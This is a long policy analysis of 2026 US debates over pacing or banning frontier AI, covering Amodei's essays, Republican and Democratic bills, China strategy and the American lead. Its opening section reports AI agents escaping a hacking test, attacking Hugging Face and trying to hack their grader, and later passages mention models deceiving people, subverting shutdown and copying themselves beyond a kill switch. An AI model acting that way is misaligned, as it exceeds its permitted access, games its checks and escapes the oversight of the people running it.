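For three years, most of the pressure to stop or slow AI came from outside the companies building the strongest models, but in the summer of 2026 it began to come from inside them too. More than a thousand employees asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown, and in September the head of Anthropic said the industry needed one. Republican leaders replied within two days that China would take the lead. But some Republicans were already using government power over AI companies or writing bills to extend it.

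### The attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

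Amodei stressed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

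That summer, more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier AI company signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Institute for Progress researchers Fist and Khan find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response.

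The signatories asked only for the "option" to slow down. They also asked for an international effort, which made the China objection harder to use against them. Fist and Khan accept that the first two claims are uncertain. They recommend preparing now for pacing, through policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

### How the September essay handles China

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Alberto also lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as a supporter. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 over safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times.

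Amodei wrote that the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then", when the 2023 letter called for a pause, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. This is an answer to Shyam Sankar, who asked the Senate in 2023 what would be different at the end of a six-month pause.

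Pacing would let training continue, unlike a pause. The first of Amodei's three steps is embedded evaluators, who would check that companies took enough time to align and protect each model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed only to this first step. The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, would need government help because some forms of it are legally difficult. He would attempt the third, coordination with authoritarian governments, only "to the extent this is possible".

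The first two steps would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, so Amodei insisted that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, he backed limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express. He agrees with the hawks that the United States has a lead worth keeping, but disagrees that the country must keep going at full speed to stay ahead, since it could also hold China back.

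His figures are compatible only if those measures work well. In September he hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. In November he estimated that American models usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months. A delay of a year or two would erase that lead unless China slowed down by a similar amount, either under an agreement or because it lacked chips.

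Anthropic had already argued that the United States would have its best chance of engaging China on safety if it first defended its advantage in computing power. Export controls would then protect the lead during a slowdown and give Beijing a reason to negotiate. mtslive's *America First* raises a more radical possibility, that the United States could pace AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model.

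### Johnson, Trump and Sacks reply

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on CNN's *State of the Union* the day after the essay was published. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, in the transcript quoted by *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*. Instead, he wanted Congress to meet the companies' leaders and work out "the right balance."

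Johnson's reply applied better to Bernie Sanders, who wanted a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence, than to Amodei, who had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson also said in the same interview that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". That objection would apply to almost any quick law, including one that only required tests. He did not explain how testing would make the United States lose its lead, and he also said that the government had to make sure the models were safe.

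Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September. He called AI takeover a hoax, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In the same series of posts, he also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that his administration had stopped Amodei and others from doing bad or potentially bad things.

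So Trump thought the government should be able to restrain AI companies, but he wanted that power to stay with the president, without new laws. This is consistent with calling AI takeover a hoax if he wanted to prevent only ordinary misuse by people. It is less consistent with Kevin Hassett's position that rogue AI was a real risk but a smaller one than an adversary with better AI.

David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. His objection, which did not depend on China, was that they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a regulator's approval. He thought their real motive was fear of lawsuits, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack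 could owe enormous sums.

This is a good point against the idea that a company must wait for Congress before acting responsibly. But it is hard to reconcile with the warnings that safety rules would lose the race, because a pause at a leading American laboratory slows the country's progress by the same amount whether a chief executive or Congress orders it. Sacks also ignored what happens to a company that slows down when its competitors don't. Anthropic put off its next training run in November, while Google, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

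Not all Republicans in Congress followed the president. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI, which Johnson had warned against, and worked with Sanders on legislation to contain the greatest dangers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts Senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push for action. Hawley's plan that month was to make developers liable for what their agents did.

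### Two conservative arguments against an agreement

That summer, before Amodei's essay, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* had argued against a slowdown. It opposed the writer Sebastian Mallaby's proposal for an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of new AI computing power in the United States.

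The essay accepts that AI carries immense risks but argues against a treaty by citing the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when that treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired them since. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan, and most American allies held back because the United States promised to defend them. According to the essay, Washington could make no equivalent promise about AI. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used freely downloadable models to attack Taiwanese government websites, so any agreement to keep such tools from spreading would come too late.

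Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is not obviously a failure, and the 2023 Financial Advisor column treated the same record as a partial success. The argument from downloadable models is stronger, but it applies to one particular danger, hacking tools that are already public. A government can't recall those, but it can still prevent the training of a much more capable system. The essay's conclusion, "Unilateral disarmament does not work", fits a one-sided ban on new computing power. It has little bearing on pacing, under which American companies would keep using their current models to find weaknesses in software and keep training new ones.

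The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects to the very idea of pacing. It notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look quaint. Like Vance, it suggests that regulation protects established companies. The GPT-2 case shows that a developer can be too cautious, but it is weak evidence about 2026 because OpenAI was predicting what people might do with the model, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had already happened.

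The Blaze also distrusts an agreement with China because foreign governments are not bound by the American Constitution, so a multinational system might restrict what AI systems may say. Inspections to catch cheating could not solve that problem, but a treaty limited to computing power, such as MIRI's draft, would mostly avoid it because it does not regulate what existing models may write.

### The rules that Republicans accepted

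In June 2026 the Trump administration itself took a frontier model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was unavailable by Friday. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access to the model from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. The reason apparently involved a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

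The government used an export control, a tool hawks had used for years to keep technology from China, but this one also disrupted an American company's business at home. Officials had shown that they would interrupt a release when they saw a threat to national security, although no law required developers to seek approval first. The same month, in an executive order on cyber threats, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*. The security review introduced in August was also voluntary.

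Members of both parties in the House wanted something firmer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems. A China hawk can easily support it, because an off switch does not delay the next model. But it protects only against systems that the developer can still reach, and an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers might keep running.

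The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Hawley's testing bill. The Los Angeles Times reports that it would put independent government auditors inside AI laboratories, though the newspaper also says it includes the kill switch, which The Straits Times places in a separate bill.

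Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is a narrow version of the state-law moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, but it offers federal rules in exchange. The bill would leave state laws protecting minors in place. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would also let more protective state laws stand. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it.

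The article is about Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" and called the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. The administration opposed it even though Utah is a Republican state and the administration was willing to take a model offline itself. The bill's requirements were mild, and comparable rules in California had not stopped American companies from keeping their lead.

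In the US Senate, John Thune and Democrats discussed tests for catastrophic dangers and mandatory reporting of the results. None of these efforts was close to becoming law when members left to campaign for the midterm elections.

Trump preferred an agreement to a law. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date.

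These steps would have seemed substantial in early 2025, when the administration was scrapping Biden's reporting rules. One of the controls is meant to keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well. But companies can withdraw from the accord, and it does not limit how fast anyone trains the next model. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

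### The dialogue with Beijing and the charge of containment

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In its statement a day later, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

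A hotline would help if AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the country under attack might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. It does not limit anyone's AI training or let either country inspect the other. MIRI's researchers had suggested beginning with modest exchanges of this kind, so the hotline could lead to something larger, but it might not.

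There was little sign of a larger agreement by December. In a footnote on 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, both from the September summit, but mentioned no later step. While Washington was talking to Beijing about the dangers of AI, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely in third countries, as WFTV's *The Latest* reports.

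Chinese commentators had expected this combination. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper also said in a headline that "slow down vs no moratorium" was not a real conflict. On this view, Amodei and Trump disagree about how fast American companies should move, but both want China to stay behind.

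The charge has some basis, since Amodei says he wants to keep the American lead and deny China chips. A Chinese official reading his essay would see a request to cooperate from someone who also wants China's companies to have less computing power. His fears can still be sincere, and he was asking American companies to slow down first. But his position makes the third step harder, because the measures that reassure American hawks also give Chinese hawks evidence for the charge.

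The Chinese reaction also casts doubt on Trump's claim that China was happy about the campaign against AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the American debate by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing might privately welcome an American slowdown, but its officials and newspapers were not promoting one.

On the same day as Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI development could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. This is better evidence than Max Tegmark's story about Musk and the Chinese officials, because it was a public statement by a serving official. It still doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits, because a party worried about its survival might instead control its developers more tightly and tell them to work faster.

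### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September plan into an outline for a law. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

Only the first of these reasons is about China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would not, even a perfectly verified treaty would not persuade him, and he disagrees with the campaigners about more than the order in which countries stop. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible.

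The outline has five parts: risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of development to the progress of safety measures. The last two would restrain American companies most.

The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. People would have time to study each model before using it to build the next. If each day of waiting delayed research by a full day, two consecutive 90-day waits would delay it by about six months, the low end of the lead he described. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

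The last part of Amodei's proposal would let the government block the training or operation of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In June he had asked only for the power to block deployment, which would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were still in testing.

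Amodei rejects a pause, but this power is a conditional pause that applies to one model at a time. It is also unilateral, since nobody could halt a Chinese model when an American agency halted an American one. A hawk could reasonably ask what happens if the government stops the leading American model while a Chinese developer is six months behind. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take precautions and can hold China back in other ways. That answer works for a short halt, but if the safety problem took two years to solve, the agency would have to choose between allowing an unsafe American model and accepting a Chinese lead.

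Anthropic adopted part of the programme. It postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. The company also planned to move more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help with research on its successors, far less than Amodei wants the law to require.

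Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A limit on capability is stricter than a limit on pace, because a model that improves slowly will eventually pass any threshold, while a cap would hold as long as governments enforced it.

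### Conservative reactions in December

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) said Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Two days later, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from his rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, thought rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Freedom Bunker raised the China objection sarcastically, saying it was sure China would adopt a speed limit too.

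Suspicion of Anthropic's motives was natural, because the company had gone public on 19 November and its shares rose by more than 10 percent on the day the essay appeared, although they were also recovering from a fall. But a government able to halt training could halt Anthropic's, and Amodei opposed letting companies use compliance with the new rules as a defence against lawsuits. The Fable episode makes Le Pogam's worry about officials harder to dismiss, because a private letter was enough to take a model offline. An agency with the power to stop training would need published standards and an appeals process, or a president could use it to punish a company he disliked.

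### The chip bills and the new Congress

Amodei also endorsed three bills that would hurt Chinese developers, and many hawks agreed with him on these. The Chip Security Act would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment that China can buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI backed all three, and in early December members of Congress were negotiating over whether to add them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year.

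The MATCH Act, for example, could serve both camps. It would restrict exports and servicing of immersion lithography systems, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. China imported roughly 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the Dutch company ASML's exports of these systems. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, argues that cutting off the supply could preserve the American advantage in computing power into the 2030s. Hawks would welcome that advantage for its own sake, and Brown also values the time it would give the United States to deal with increasingly powerful AI.

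The administration had been moving the other way. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Alibaba and ByteDance had helped shape Nvidia's feedback to officials on the conditions for such sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes growing support for tighter controls in both parties.

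The midterm elections in November also changed who could block a law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Johnson would lose control of the House floor agenda in January. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, presents the second essay as a response to elections that Trump had lost over AI. Wiblin is more cautious and ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

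A bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat agreed. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Export controls might attract that many Republicans, but Wiblin doubts that strong rules for American developers would at the current level of concern. Congress could therefore pass Amodei's three chip bills and leave out his five principles. That would give the hawks a larger lead over China without requiring American companies to use any of it for safety.

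Wiblin suggests one restraint on American training that hawks might support. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, and proposes that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Jason Matheny gave the Senate the same reason for a pause in 2023, that companies should fix their security first.

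## The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want companies to stop advanced AI development at once and never build superintelligence. Wiblin's proposal, by contrast, would delay stronger models only until companies had secured their model weights. Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

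### Two tests for superintelligence

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Sanders and Casar tightened the first test before they introduced the bill. Their original one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 version, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

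The change in wording could have determined whether an existing product was legal. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which only has to match human abilities. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have used Brockman's statement as evidence that OpenAI was already selling a banned system.

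The new wording still does not specify whose performance counts. The usual definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform all humans, but "human cognitive performance" could mean that of a typical adult. A model could beat a typical adult at most tasks long before it could beat the best specialist in each field. Developers who risk prison would want Congress to specify which standard applies.

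The second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on compute limits because nobody can safely test for such an ability. Sanders and Casar use a compute threshold only for the pause and the licensing that follows it. Their permanent ban depends on the two definitions, so someone would have to judge whether a model met them, possibly before it was finished.

The bill is also stricter than the October 2025 statement. The statement's prohibition could end once its two conditions were met, while only a new act of Congress could lift the bill's ban. Stuart Russell's description of the statement as "not a ban" therefore doesn't apply to the bill, and a person could reasonably sign the statement and oppose the bill.

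### Which models the threshold covers

The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. PauseAI uses the same threshold to mark systems more powerful than GPT-4. The threshold in Hawley's testing bill and the FRONTIER Act is ten times as high.

Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, nearly four times the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold in about 28 hours, compared with just under three hours for MIRI's limit, and companies train their flagship models for weeks or months. They seldom publish the number of operations for their newest models, but OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 4 are almost certainly above the threshold, and probably far above it. Any worthwhile successor would be above it too.

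DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a third of the limit, so an American company could have trained the same model during the pause. It could probably train a better one now. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a run just under the limit two years after V3 would match one that used about 30 times V3's compute with the older methods. American developers could therefore keep training useful models, though not their best ones. That should slightly reassure China hawks, but campaigners for a ban would see a loophole that grows every year unless the government lowers the limit.

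Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The pause and the rules after it

Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That would probably take more than a year, because the president would have to find a secretary the Senate would confirm, hire people who understand frontier models (many of whom work for the companies that build them) and write rules that could survive a lawsuit.

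This gives the president a great deal of control over the pause, because its end would depend on staffing the department. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Trump, who opposes it, would have reason to quickly appoint people who would write lenient rules. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter had no clear end either, but it was only a request to companies, while the bill's would be compulsory.

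After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could refuse either the charter or the final approval, so Dean Ball's term "veto point" fits this bill, though it misdescribed Hawley's.

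The sponsors also want to restrict abilities they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a system that had them. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

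A literal ban would cause immediate problems because existing models have deceived people in experiments. Removing dangerous capabilities is a gentler remedy but may be technically hard. A model that finds software vulnerabilities so that engineers can fix them has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and a developer can't easily remove the second ability while keeping the first.

Casar also said that the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei would slow but not forbid. The phrase "instead of humans" is hard to apply when people and AI share the work. Engineers already use AI to write code for new models. If a person approves each step without really checking it, the AI is arguably developing its successor even though a human is formally in charge.

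People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders's office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably the loss of the right to exist or do business. A rich company might treat Hawley's minimum fine as a cost of training, but an executive is much less likely to risk 20 years in prison. The bill's penalties should therefore deter American companies well, but they would not deter a laboratory in Hangzhou.

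### Stopping before China does

The pause and the ban would bind American developers from the start, whatever China did and even without an international agreement. The bill would also make it national policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

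By contrast, neither MIRI's draft nor the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would make American companies stop before China had signed. Sanders and Casar could have included a similar condition, such as letting the pause lapse after a year if Beijing refused to negotiate. If talks failed, the bill as written would still leave the United States with a permanent ban on superintelligence that China did not share.

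In response, Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough" to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty (carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar also cited Cold War agreements in a broadcast interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

The comparison supports a treaty but not stopping first. Reagan kept deploying medium-range missiles in Europe while his officials negotiated, and he agreed to scrap them in 1987 only because Gorbachev agreed to scrap his too. A hawk could cite this as proof that the United States gets agreements by having something to trade. The agreement also took years of talks and an unusually willing Soviet leader.

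Casar has two more direct answers. The first is that limits at home would show Beijing that Washington is serious. This argument has some force, because a government that gives something up is more believable than one that only makes speeches. The Global Times had dismissed Amodei's plan as a way of holding China back, and a law that threatened American executives with prison would be harder to dismiss. But the bill's export controls would weaken the message, since Beijing sees them as containment.

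The larger problem is that the ban would weaken the United States' bargaining position. Once American companies had stopped, Chinese negotiators could wait for their own developers to catch up. Washington could threaten to let American companies resume, but carrying out that threat would require Congress to repeal the ban or the department's rules to allow more training. A pause that ended automatically unless China joined would show the same seriousness while preserving the threat to resume.

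Casar's second answer is that an American pause would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese models learn from American ones. He points to Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which hawks often complain about. Hawks can't easily call distillation a grave loss to the United States and also say that China would lose nothing without new American models. But the answer shows only that China would slow down somewhat. For the bill to be safe on a hawk's terms, China would have to slow down nearly as much as the United States. Whether that would happen depends on how much Chinese developers get from American models and how much they can do alone.

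In a weaker reply reported by Roll Call, Casar noted that some people in the technology industry objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement, then said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry." This is a reason to make safety rules compulsory, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two leading countries should do so.

### Opponents in both parties

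The opposition includes Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, also makes the China argument against a pause. The objection therefore won't disappear when Republicans lose control of Congress, and Casar will have to answer it within his own party.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected for a different reason (ITIF 2026). He called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar's point about medical breakthroughs only partly answers this. Existing models and smaller new ones would remain available, but patients would have to wait for any treatment that only the next frontier model could have found.

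From the right, Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously" but does not trust Washington to handle them. It notes that the Postal Service lost $9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and Amtrak nearly $600 million, but concedes that this doesn't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its better argument is that a cabinet department could become political. A secretary whom the president could fire at will would decide which companies got charters and which models they could release. The Trump administration had already taken Claude Fable 5 offline with a private letter, and the bill would give a president far more power than that.

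Some people who fear superintelligence also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called on Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. He may object partly to a ban coming before such a deal, although he did not say so in the statement.

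Some employees of AI laboratories support the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements go much further than the summer's open letter, in which 1,300 employees asked only for the option of slowing down. The endorsements come from individuals, and the newspaper names no frontier company among the supporters.

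### No known Republican sponsor

Accounts of the bill's launch name no Republican sponsors or endorsers. Anna Paulina Luna had worked with Sanders on legislation against the greatest dangers of AI, but the accounts don't list her as a supporter of this ban.

Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement and endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but he may not support the bill. In mid-September, after Sanders had announced it, the two men attended the same AI conference in Washington. The Los Angeles Times reports no comment from Bannon on the bill, and attending the same conference is weak evidence that he supports it. Glenn Beck also signed the statement, but the column in Blaze Media, which he founded, doesn't show what he thinks of the bill. A populist could want to stop superintelligence and still dislike a permanent federal department that licenses technology companies, especially one designed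 by a democratic socialist.

Republicans did back milder measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. Lawler could support them without answering the China objection because they would not stop anyone from training a model.

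### What the midterms change

The Senate version is S. 5493 and the House version is H.R. 10538. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were in committee in early November. From the start, the Associated Press had described the bill as unlikely to pass. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

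They would do so in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, WSVN; Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). The next day, *US midterm election results 2026* (The Indian Express, 2026) gave Democrats and allied independents 54 Senate seats with two races undecided, and the later total is 56. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, replacing Guthrie, and decide which bills get hearings and votes. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, where 218 are a majority, so they could pass the bill there without Republican votes even if 41 of their own members voted against it.

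The bill faces a harder path in the Senate, where its sponsors would need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. Trump, who will be president until January 2029, has vowed to veto legislation from the Democratic Congress, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators. None has publicly supported the bill. Republican senators are less likely to back a ban that binds American developers before Chinese ones than almost any other AI measure.

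It is also doubtful that voters asked for a ban. The Associated Press attributed the election result to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. Landes reports that communities voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but the main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Soon after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Those are the main parts of the Sanders-Casar bill, and Democratic leaders could take up the regulator without the pause or the ban.

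The election may matter more on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where many of the arguments against a pause begin. Ro Khanna of California is its senior Democrat and would normally become chair in January if Democrats win the House and keep the committee. He has called for a full pause on self-improving AI. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which a hawk might also accept.

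## How much of the American lead a slowdown would cost

In December 2026 an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk quantified Greg Casar's claim that an American pause would slow Chinese AI too. It estimated that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. It concluded that the United States could slow down more than most people think and still lead, perhaps without an agreement with China. The estimates test two premises of the China objection: that the United States leads, and that an American halt would not slow China much.

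### A gap measured by release dates

The usual estimate of the American lead, seven months, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

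Those data end in December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap of nearly nine points equals about seven and a half months of progress. But individual scores are uncertain. The range for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, which is almost a year of progress, so the three-year average is more reliable than any single comparison.

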